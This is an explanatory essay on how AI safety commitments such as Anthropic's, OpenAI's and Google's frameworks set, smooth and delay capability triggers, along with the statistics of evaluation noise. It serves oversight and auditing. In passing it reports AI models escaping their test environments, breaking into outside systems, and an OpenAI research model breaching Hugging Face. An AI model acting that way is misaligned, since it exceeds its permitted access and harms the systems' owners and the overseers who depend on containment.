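# Smoothing and hysteresis in the indicators that trigger AI safety commitments

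## How a capability trigger works, and why it can fire wrongly or late

An if-then commitment is an AI safety promise that takes effect only under a stated condition. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the standard form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to build them. Companies have mostly made these promises voluntarily, though a regulator could also impose them. People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on the promise, which is part of its appeal. It requires safeguards next year if the capability arrives by then, and little beyond the cost of running tests if the capability never arrives.

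It is hard to tell when a capability trigger has been met because nobody can observe a capability directly. Developers run tests instead, and the scores vary with the choice of questions, the graders and the skill of whoever prompted the model. A developer that reacts to every high score will sometimes adopt costly safeguards it doesn't need, and may drop them a month later, but waiting for confirmation may mean acting too late. Control engineers have long dealt with this problem by using smoothing, which averages out the noise, and hysteresis, which sets different thresholds for entering and leaving a state.

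### From threat to safeguard

A commitment connects a threat to a safeguard through several steps, and noise enters in the middle ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went through all of these steps in May 2025 before releasing Claude Opus 4.

The threat was that someone with basic scientific training would use the model in place of an expert adviser on biological weapons. The threat determines the danger level, which is the true level of capability at which the stricter safeguards must already be in place. Anthropic set it at the point where a model could significantly help a person with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and deploy such a weapon. The Carnegie Endowment paper is more specific, setting it where a malicious actor with perhaps $50,000 and six months would have a better than 10 percent chance of success.

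Developers could have based their thresholds on computing power or estimated risk instead of capability. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the options. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Estimated risk would be the most direct measure, and aviation regulators limit it per flight hour, but AI has no comparable record of past failures from which to estimate it. Most developers chose capability as a compromise.

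Developers can't safely test whether a model helps novices build and release a real weapon by having them do it, so they measure an indicator, a quantity that stands in for the capability. The system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's public report on the model's tests, describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25% ± 13% and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%, an "uplift" of 2.53 times. Anthropic considered an uplift of 2.8 times or less an acceptable risk and 5 times or more a significant additional risk.

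The result fell just inside the acceptable range. If the internet-only group had averaged 22%, three points lower, the same model would have shown an uplift of 2.86 and exceeded the limit. If the ±13 describes the spread among participants, chance alone moves the average of a group this small by about four points, which is more than that difference.

Other tests in the same round gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of danger. It scored 0.72 on the other, in the middle range, where more testing was needed. It beat the experts on 17 of 33 bioweapons questions, far below Anthropic's threshold of 27.

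Anthropic concluded that it could not rule the danger out, so it released Opus 4 under its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards: filters that block weapons-related exchanges, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic acknowledges that it had not established that the model needed them. It might remove or adjust the protections if further testing put Opus 4 below the threshold.

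### Dashboards and triggers

A trigger is a rule that requires a stated action when an indicator meets a stated condition. Many published measurements don't require anyone to act. A risk dashboard, for example, shows indicators and lets readers decide how to respond.

OpenAI's framework contains a trigger. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, according to the text reproduced in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Risk Reports that Anthropic now publishes every three to six months are closer to a dashboard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires each report to assess the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it, but under the policy a finding of high risk does not by itself stop anything. Some triggers have milder consequences. In October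 2024, Anthropic demoted its threshold for a model's ability to copy and sustain itself, so that reaching it led to more testing and faster preparation instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards.

Noise does less harm on a dashboard than in a trigger. A dashboard can show the raw scores beside the smoothed line, so the reader loses no information. A trigger has to produce a single decision on a particular date, and smoothing the scores changes that date.

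### From the first policies to February 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked out the idea with several developers in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR asked each developer to state what level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to go on. The first company policy, from Anthropic (2023), took effect on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic wrote that perhaps the policy's most notable feature was a commitment to pause scaling or delay releases whenever the company's ability to build larger models outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures.

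OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to do the same. By December 2025 METR had counted twelve published policies. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Lawmakers had begun to build on these policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

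On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, sets out the company's two reasons. The first was that a developer that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals. The second was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one brought expensive safeguards or even a halt. The second reason matters for trigger design, because a rule that waits for more evidence gives a company with that incentive a respectable excuse to avoid finding out whether a model has crossed the threshold.

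Williams and Freund worried that the change made unsafe releases more likely. But they thought the loss was smaller than it looked, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

Under version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations: when it has a clear lead with a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. It also remains free to pause at other times, and has done so. CyberScoop reported on 30 November that the company had held back a new model (*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave as the reason a judgement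 that the filters against misuse were not yet good enough for a model that capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a general halt to AI development but wants legislation to include speed limits.

### What can go wrong, with a thermostat

Suppose a storeroom holds medicine that spoils at 27 degrees, and a thermostat starts a cooling unit when its sensor reads 25. Here 27 is the danger level, and 25 is the alert threshold, the reading at which the response starts. The two degrees between them are the safety margin, which gives the cooling unit time to work.

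A false alarm happens when the sensor reads 25.2 in a room that is at 24.5, and the unit starts unnecessarily. A missed alarm happens when the room passes 25 but the sensor reads low and the unit never starts. More often the unit starts late, and the time between the real crossing and the start is the detection delay. If the room hovers around 25, the unit may switch on and off every few seconds. This repeated switching, caused by noise rather than any real change, is called flip-flopping.

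One remedy is damping, which means deliberately slowing the response. The thermostat could average its last ten readings, or follow a persistence rule and start the unit only after three high readings in a row. Another remedy is hysteresis, where the unit starts at 25 but stops only at 23. A third is a minimum stay, which keeps the unit running for at least ten minutes once it has started.

These remedies all make the unit switch on and off less often, but they have different drawbacks. Damping the start makes the unit start later in a warming room. Hysteresis doesn't change when the unit starts, provided the designer keeps the same starting threshold. Its only drawback is some extra cooling at the end.

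A thermostat reads its sensor every few seconds, so waiting for three readings delays it only briefly. A serious test of a dangerous capability, however, can take weeks of expert work. Anthropic (2026) reports that in October 2024 it lengthened the interval between its main evaluations from three months to six months, to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. At that interval, a rule that needs three high readings in a row fires a year after the first one.

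### Three kinds of indicator

A room can cool down again. Some of the things that AI developers measure cannot, and the rule has to fit the thing.

A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, do not change once training ends. If the model scores 62 in March and 57 in April, the drop comes from the measurement, not from a loss of capability. Low scores can have mundane causes. On one set of research tasks, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355 where the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored 0.440, and it suspected that part of the gap arose because staff had tuned the prompts for the older model. Users may even get more out of a fixed model over time, as they find better prompts and give it better tools.

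A lower score later is therefore not by itself a reason to relax the safeguards. To relax them, a developer needs evidence that the earlier high score was wrong, for instance that the model had memorised the answers.

Rates of misbehaviour and incidents are different because they can actually fall. CyberScoop reports that in the summer of 2026, models from several companies got out of their test environments, and some broke into outside systems. A developer can count such events per thousand runs, retrain the model or tighten the environment, and count again. An exit rule makes sense for these rates, but a rate may be low only because the safeguards are working, and it may rise again once the developer removes them.

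The pace of progress across models can also rise and fall. One of Anthropic's current thresholds concerns a doubling of the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and Anthropic compares that rate with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models. A developer needs results from several models to estimate the rate, so the measurement involves some delay even before anyone adds damping.

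### A running example

An invented example gives the calculations something to work on. No real model or test lies behind the numbers.

A developer is training a model and saves checkpoints, versions of it from successive points in the training. Once a month it gives the newest checkpoint a test with a scale from 0 to 100. True capability rises by 2 points a month, and the danger level is 60. Each score equals the true capability plus a random error, which follows the normal bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, so about two scores in three land within 3 points of the truth. If month 0 is the month in which true capability reaches 60, then:

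score in month *t* = 60 + 2*t* + error

The errors are independent, so a high error this month doesn't make one next month more likely. This assumption favors averaging. If nobody has found the right way to prompt the model, the test can score too low every month, and averaging more scores won't correct that.

The simplest trigger fires at the first score of 60 or more, with no damping and no safety margin.

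| Month | True capability | Chance that this month's score is 60 or more | Chance that the trigger first fires this month |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 54 | 2% | 2% |
| −2 | 56 | 9% | 9% |
| −1 | 58 | 25% | 22% |
| 0 | 60 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 62 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 64 | 91% | 8% |
| 3 | 66 | 98% | 1% |

The trigger fires early, on time and late about a third of the time each. Most early firings come only one month ahead, so the developer applies safeguards a month before it would have needed them anyway. Late firings leave a dangerous model without its safeguards for a month or more. Because capability keeps rising, a trigger that fails to fire on time still fires eventually.

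Suppose the same rule also lifts the safeguards after any score below 60. A developer that introduced them on time, in month 0, would then have a one-in-four chance of lifting them in month 1, when the model is more capable than before.

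## Finding the delays already written into AI safety commitments

The trigger in the running example has no damping, so it is easy to work out when it will fire. Published commitments are harder to read because developers rarely use terms like "smoothing" or "persistence rule". They write instead that progress must be "extended", that a change must be "material", or that something must happen "sustainably", and each of these requirements can delay when somebody has to act.

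An auditor can find most of these delays by asking what the developer averages, over what period, what has to persist before the trigger fires, and who decides that it has persisted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. All three worry that models could start to improve faster than people can oversee them, but each put its delay in a different place.

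### Checking the version

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023. It reworded its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, in version 3.4, so an audit based on a copy saved in March would use outdated wording. Google published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026, the same date that the company's web announcement (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) gives for its latest update.

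OpenAI's case is less clear. In August 2026, after one of its research models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" version 2 of its framework, which dates from April 2025. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a rewrite. But three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still sorted its tests into the version 2 categories. The larger of the two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra, was rated "High" for self-improvement, the lower of OpenAI's two danger levels, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Version 2 therefore still seems to be in force, though an auditor should expect a replacement.

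### OpenAI: five times the pace, for several months

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level for self-improvement when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must then meet a stricter security standard. If a model reaches the next level, Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

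A model can reach Critical by meeting either of two indicators. The leading indicator, which should appear before research speeds up, is that the model is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator appears only once research has sped up. The model must cause a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and must do so "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example, which implies about twenty weeks per generation in 2024.

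"Sustainably for several months" is a persistence rule, but it is easy to overlook because OpenAI put it in the definition of the capability, not in the testing procedure. Under that definition, a model that has sustained the faster pace for only two months isn't Critical yet, so there is no detection delay. An auditor should instead measure the delay from when the pace rises, because the danger OpenAI describes, that new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than its oversight can cope with, begins then.

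The clause also contains a little averaging. A generation is a step between two models, so even the fastest reading covers about four weeks.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, then reviews the test results and uses "holistic judgment" to say whether a model has reached a threshold. It can also ask for a deeper investigation first. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The body of the framework sets no deadline for any of these steps.

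### Does it fire too late?

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* mainly argues that the Critical threshold triggers too late and that nobody can measure it. The post appeared in May 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish.

The first complaint depends on how much progress accumulates during a wait, which is the pace multiplied by the length of the wait. The post takes "several months" to mean six, assumes that the pace stays at exactly five times the 2024 rate, and puts the result at roughly three years of progress. But six months at that pace gives 30 months of progress, or two and a half years. Reaching three years would take just over seven months at that pace, or a period of acceleration beforehand. For instance, if the pace rose evenly from one to five times the 2024 rate over two months, it would average three times that rate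 and add another six months of progress.

The correction does little to fix the clause. At four weeks per generation, six months is enough for six generations of models, each as large a step as the one from o1 to o3. If "several" means three months, 15 months of progress would still occur during the wait. Assuming a constant pace is also generous, as the post points out, because research that has already sped up fivefold may well keep speeding up. If the pace doubled again after three months, six months would bring 45 months of progress.

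The post also dismisses the leading indicator, which ought to trigger earlier. It argues that by the time a model does AI research better than the best humans, there is little time left to act. OpenAI also doesn't name a benchmark for "superhuman".

On measurement, the post objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, say how to compare releases, or put a number on "several". It adds that even the best-measured trends are very uncertain, citing an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how quickly training algorithms improve. The estimate's 95% range runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, about a threefold spread. The post suggests that a fivefold speed-up lasting several months might already be within the measurement error.

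That last step probably goes too far. If the estimates for 2024 and for today each had that much error, independently, a measured fivefold speed-up would be compatible with a true one of about 2.2 to 11 times. OpenAI could therefore be confident that progress had sped up, but it could not tell a threefold speed-up from a fivefold one, and estimates based on only a few months of data would be rougher still. A persistence rule needs the date when the several months began, and nobody could determine that date from such estimates.

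OpenAI has since published more measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers how much the company's staff use coding agents, how many experiments they run, and how its models score on an in-house capabilities index. An index like that could provide the missing measure if OpenAI wrote it into the framework and stated how many points make a generation. The GPT-6.2 system card has sections on evaluations for Critical capability in biology and cybersecurity, but the corresponding section for self-improvement is about High capability.

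The post also objects that OpenAI evaluates its own models. In the system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator. The post proposes that OpenAI halt when a model's time horizon, as measured by METR, passes two months, with an independent body making the decision. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Two months is the post's estimate of how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading machine learning conference, though the post acknowledges that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. A rule based on a model's capability doesn't require the months of observation that a rule based on the rate of improvement does, but noise in METR's estimates would still be a problem.

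### The case for waiting

OpenAI has good reasons to want some persistence. One fast generation is weak evidence that AI has sped up research, because the gap between two releases also depends on when a company decides to finish and ship a model. A new technique can also produce a single jump that nobody repeats. OpenAI's framework notes that advances in reasoning had unlocked new capabilities with less training than before, and such progress could look like AI-driven acceleration even if humans had done the research. A false alarm would also be unusually disruptive, because the response is to stop developing the model.

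A short burst of acceleration is also less dangerous. If progress runs at five times the old pace for one month and then returns to normal, models end up four months ahead of schedule, and the people overseeing them have a chance to catch up. Sustained acceleration doesn't give them that chance, so persistence is part of what makes acceleration dangerous.

In the meantime, OpenAI's framework still commits it to start work on safeguards once a system "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and to add safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" Critical. The company has already acted on provisional evidence in cybersecurity, where the definition of Critical includes no waiting period. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model and extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools. It confirmed the rating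 25 days later in *Path to Astra*.

These are good reasons to ask for confirmation, but they don't justify waiting several months for it. A delay matters more when the indicator measures speed, because the faster capability is rising, the further it rises during the wait. In the running example, capability rises by 2 points a month, so it rises 6 points during a three-month wait. At five times that pace it would rise 30 points, and at ten times, 60. A rule that fixes its wait in calendar months therefore works worst when progress is fast, which is the situation it is meant to detect. OpenAI could count generations instead. Three fast generations in a row would be reasonable evidence of a trend, and the wait would get shorter as the pace increased.

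### Anthropic: twice the pace, against a long baseline

Anthropic sets a lower threshold, a doubled rate of progress, at which one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. Gains in AI multiply, so if a normal year's improvements are worth a ninefold increase in computing power, a doubled year's are worth an 81-fold increase. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. A model can also cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

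The new pace has to be double both the rate that Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate of "extended progress" it has seen without significant help from AI. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models.

This second baseline contains an average, but the averaging doesn't delay the trigger, because it covers only past generations. Averaging the latest readings would add a delay. Suppose that scores on some index rose at 10, 18 and 11 points a year over three generations of equal length. The 18 may have been luck. If Anthropic used its fastest single generation as the baseline, progress would have to reach 36 points a year to count as doubled. The average over all three generations is 13, so the trigger fires at 26. Averaging therefore stops one lucky generation from setting the threshold too high. The threshold still leans high, because Anthropic uses the fastest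 extended stretch rather than a typical one.

Limiting the baseline to progress made without much help from AI also matters. If the pace of progress grew by 30% with every generation and Anthropic compared each generation with the average of the previous three, the newest would always be about 1.65 times as fast as that average. The trigger would never fire, even though the pace would more than double every three generations. A baseline fixed in the past avoids this problem. But somebody has to decide when AI's help became significant, and choosing a later date could include some of the acceleration in the baseline.

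For the current pace, the policy requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" the doubling, and the word "expect" removes much of the delay. If the pace doubled on 1 January and the rule required a full year of observations, the trigger would fire at the end of December, after two years' worth of progress at the old pace. Under the actual wording, Anthropic could act in March based on models still in training, or even before the pace had changed. But the policy doesn't specify how likely a doubling has to be before Anthropic "expects" it, or set a schedule for making forecasts, so it allows early action without ensuring it.

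Anthropic added one more filter in July 2026. If AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays level, Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed, because the level trend might continue. That is reasonable, but it means that AI could be doing far more of the research while the indicator stays flat. If the other factors then stopped holding progress back, the pace could jump with little warning. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

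The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The reporting schedule adds a delay for everyone outside the company. Risk Reports can come six months apart and contain information that may be up to 30 days old at publication, so a change that just misses one report may take about seven months to appear in the next. For an internally deployed model with significantly greater risks, Anthropic promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that the risks are greater, but there is no deadline for making that determination.

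### Google: ignoring small changes

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for research acceleration when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially from historical rates. The framework gives neither a multiple nor a number of months. Taken literally, this threshold is a lagging indicator, because it describes something that has already happened. A second threshold covers a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost.

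Google sets alert thresholds slightly below these levels to get some warning. An alert is supposed to show that a model might reach the danger level before Google's next full assessment. How well this works depends on the timing of that assessment, which is also the source of Google's damping.

Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, but doesn't automatically repeat the assessment for later versions. When a later version comes out of post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training, Google first checks how much it has changed, using the model's size, its scores on general benchmarks and similar information. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and Google believes the gain could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

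Control engineers call this kind of filter a deadband, a range within which changes produce no response. It saves Google from repeating weeks of expert testing after every minor update. Many small changes can add up to a large one, so Google rightly compares each new version with the last one that went through a full assessment. Suppose the developer in the running example last did a full assessment at a capability of 50 and ignores gains of less than 5 points. Versions at 52 and 54 wouldn't trigger another assessment, but a version at 56 would. If the developer instead compared each version with the one just before it, the gain would be 2 points every time, and it would never reassess, even after the model had passed the danger level of 60.

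One weakness of this filter is that its first check relies heavily on general benchmarks, which can miss specific dangers. A new version could become much better at planning a cyberattack, for example, while its general scores barely change. Google may also run shortened versions of its dangerous-capability tests at this stage, which would catch some of these cases, but these tests are optional under the framework. An auditor should ask how often Google runs them.

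It is also hard to tell who decides whether to accept a risk. Google assigns this decision to the "appropriate governance function" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, but doesn't name a person or a committee.

### The three rules compared

None of these rules for AI that speeds up AI research has an exit condition based on the pace of progress slowing again.

| | Window | Persistence | Exit rule | Decider |
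|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | One model generation, about four weeks at the Critical pace, compared with 2024 | "Several months" at five times the 2024 pace; none for the leading indicator | The halt ends once OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Baseline of at least three model generations; no set window for the current pace | None required, because Anthropic may act on an expected doubling | None for the threshold; a delay that depends on Anthropic's lead ends when it no longer believes it has one | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
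| Google, version 3.1 | No set period for "historical rates"; later versions compared with the last fully assessed one | None stated; a later version needs a material gain before a full reassessment | None for the threshold; deployment can go ahead once Google judges the remaining risk acceptable | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |

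## Measuring how far an evaluation score moves by chance

Persistence rules and safety margins protect a developer against chance movements in a score, so choosing a sensible size for either requires knowing how large those movements are. Statisticians describe them with the standard error, which is the typical distance between one measured score and the average the same model would get over endless repeats of the test. When errors follow the bell curve, about 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of that average.

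An AI test has five main sources of chance error:

- **Questions:** the developer happened to pick these questions and not others.
- **Attempts:** the model answers differently from one attempt to the next.
- **Infrastructure:** the computers running the test crash or run out of time.
- **Training:** the model started from random initial weights, set by a "seed", and saw its data in a random order.
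- **Checkpoint:** another checkpoint from the same week would have scored slightly differently.

A noise budget puts a size on each source. If they are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard errors) add up:

variance of the score = T + C + I + Q/*n* + R/(*n* × *k*)

Here *n* is the number of questions and *k* is the number of attempts at each. T stands for training seed and data order, C for the choice of checkpoint, and I for infrastructure faults that affect a whole test session. Q is larger when the model finds some questions much easier than others, and R is larger when the result of a single attempt at a question is hard to predict. Adding questions shrinks both the Q and R terms, while adding attempts shrinks only the R term. Neither affects T, C or I.

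T belongs in the budget only when the developer wants to generalise beyond the model in hand, for example from a small trial model to a large one. If a finished model is more capable because of a lucky seed, it still has that capability.

### Questions and repeated attempts

If each answer is right or wrong and the model tries each question once, Q and R add up to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's overall success rate. At a 50% success rate that is 0.25, so 100 questions give a standard error of √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 points. Halving the error takes four times as many questions, so 400 questions give a standard error of 2.5 points.

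Repeated attempts at the same questions reduce the standard error only modestly, because a model tends to pass or fail the same questions every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed third was 50%, then Q is about 0.167 and R about 0.083. With 100 such tasks, making six attempts at each instead of one, as METR does, would lower the standard error from 5.0 points to 4.2. Unlimited attempts would lower it only to 4.1. Trying 138 different tasks once each would give about the same standard error as those 600 attempts.

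Similar questions also add less information than unrelated ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's 228 tasks fall into 79 families. An AI's results within a family tend to be similar. If all 228 tasks were unrelated, the standard error at a 50% score would be 3.3 points. If the families were the same size and a model always passed or failed a whole family, it would be 5.6 points. The actual standard error is somewhere between these two figures.

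In the running example, scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. A 400-question test could have that standard deviation if questions and attempts contributed 2.5 points, the choice of checkpoint 1.5 and infrastructure 0.7, since √(2.5² + 1.5² + 0.7²) ≈ 3.0. This calculation omits T because the developer is following a single training run. The table compares ways to reduce the error. It uses the GPT-5 split between Q and R and assumes that the five checkpoints are close enough together to be equally capable.

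| Monthly test | Attempts needed | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 400 questions, one attempt each | 400 | 3.0 |
| The same questions, six attempts each | 2,400 | 2.7 |
| The same questions, one attempt by each of the last five checkpoints | 2,000 | 2.4 |
| 1,600 questions, one attempt each | 1,600 | 2.1 |
| Unlimited questions | Unlimited | 1.7 |

The attempts are best used on new questions, but someone has to write them, and for dangerous capabilities that takes expensive expert time. Spreading repeated attempts over several checkpoints is also better than repeating the test on a single checkpoint.

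If a developer reuses its questions every month, questions that happen to suit the model will probably still suit it next month, so this part of the error doesn't average out. In the example it is about 2.0 of the 3 points, so an average of three monthly scores would have a standard error of 2.4 points, not the 1.7 that the usual formula gives. The running example assumes independent errors, which requires fresh questions each month. Reused questions are better for measuring change, because most of the luck cancels when the developer subtracts one month's score from the next.

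### Broken test runs

Tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, need much more infrastructure than question-and-answer tests. METR's roughly 1,000 runs per model should take about a day, but they often need restarting because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. With these delays and the checks for cheating, an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

When an evaluation has few runs, a single fault can change the score substantially. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of whether models could break into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped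 the twelfth. GPT-6 Astra's score is 92% if that attempt counts as a failure and 100% if it is left out.

The standard error formula also fails here. It gives an error of zero for a score of 100%, but a model with a true success rate of 78% has a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12.

Most faults lower the score, so a developer will want to rerun the affected attempts. But people look harder for faults in failed attempts than in successful ones. If a model succeeds half the time and staff rerun a fifth of its failures, the expected score rises from 50% to 55% with no change in the model. The developer should decide what counts as a fault before anyone sees the results.

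### How much checkpoints and training runs vary

*Signal and Noise* (2025) contains the most detailed measurements of C and T. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, tested 465 language models on 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The models had from 60 million to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

The paper defines noise as the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by the average of those scores. It defines signal as the largest gap in score between any two comparable models, divided by the average score of all the models compared. A benchmark is useful when the gaps between models are large compared with the variation across one model's checkpoints.

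To test whether the variation in scores between late checkpoints could stand in for other kinds of noise, the researchers trained 20 models with a billion parameters each. Ten differed only in their random seed and ten only in the order of their training data. Across benchmarks, the variation between the last checkpoints closely tracked the variation between seeds (R² = 0.82), between data orders (0.86) and between checkpoints over a whole training run (0.95). R² is the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line relationship with another, and 1 means a perfect fit.

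This is convenient because using saved checkpoints requires no extra training, while measuring seed noise directly means training the model again. But the correlations show only that benchmarks with noisier final checkpoints also tend to vary more between seeds, not that the two amounts are equal, so a developer can't use one number for both in the budget. The evidence on seeds also comes from small models and short-answer tests, and may not apply to an agent that works for hours.

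Chance can move a score considerably. Over the last 30 checkpoints of billion-parameter models, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied across a range of 1.7 percentage points. Estimating this variation takes many checkpoints. An estimate from five checkpoints was usually more than 20% off the figure from 30. An estimate from 20 was within 20% of that figure at least nine times in ten on most benchmarks.

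Heineman and colleagues then averaged the scores of the final checkpoints and measured how often the better of two small models, trained on different data, was also the better one at larger scale. Averaging raised that rate from 68.9% to 71.3% for the overall score across the 30 benchmarks. The rate rose by less than a percentage point on most individual benchmarks and fell slightly on a few. When the researchers used small models to predict a large model's score, averaging also cut the error from 1.03% to 0.86% for the overall score and from 11.3% to 2.3% for the average of six mathematics tests.

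Two of their other findings suggest that adding more questions does not always help. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the 16 subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratio ranked models more reliably than the full set did. Faulty questions may be part of the reason, since ten of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were also among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios. A safety team should be careful about dropping the noisiest parts of a test, because those parts may be the ones that cover the threat.

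The researchers also found that the signal-to-noise ratio on a coding benchmark rose from 2.0 to 41.8 when they scored the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, a measure closely related to perplexity. Marking answers right or wrong discards information about near misses. However, the method needs a known correct answer, and an open-ended task such as breaking into a network may have many correct answers.

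### Reporting the best of several checkpoints

Some developers test several checkpoints and report the highest score. If the checkpoints are equally capable, their scores differ only by chance. The probability that five independent scores all fall below a given level is the probability for one score raised to the fifth power. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of the five will therefore average 1.16 standard deviations above the true value. The excess is 0.56 standard deviations for two checkpoints and 1.54 for ten.

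With the running example's standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five scores would be about 3.5 points too high on average. If all five checkpoints answered the same questions in one session, the excess would be closer to 2.4 points, because luck in the choice of questions would raise or lower all five scores together.

Reporting the best of several scores is misleading when a company advertises its model, but it can be useful in a safety test. At the danger level of 60, a single score has a 50% chance of reaching the threshold, while the best of five independent scores has a 97% chance. Using the best of five also makes early alarms more likely, raising the chance of one from 9% to 38% at a true capability of 56.

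A developer has another reason to look at the maximum when the checkpoints really do differ and any of them could be released or stolen, because the strongest one then determines the danger. To measure its strength, the developer can pick the top scorer on one set of questions and retest it on another, which removes most of the luck.

The number of checkpoints must stay fixed, because otherwise a developer could lower its reported score by 3.5 points by testing one checkpoint instead of five. When a low score is good, as with a rate of cheating, the highest of the five scores is still the cautious one to report, because the lowest would make the model look safer than it is.

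### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is among the most closely watched measures of AI progress. METR first pays skilled people to complete each task and takes an average of the successful times. It then runs the AI on the same tasks and fits a falling curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the time horizon.

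To estimate the error, METR repeats the calculation on many random resamples of its data, drawing task families first, then tasks, then attempts. In a review of its modelling choices, METR (2026) found that the resulting 95% intervals often extend a factor of two above and below the estimate. Most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

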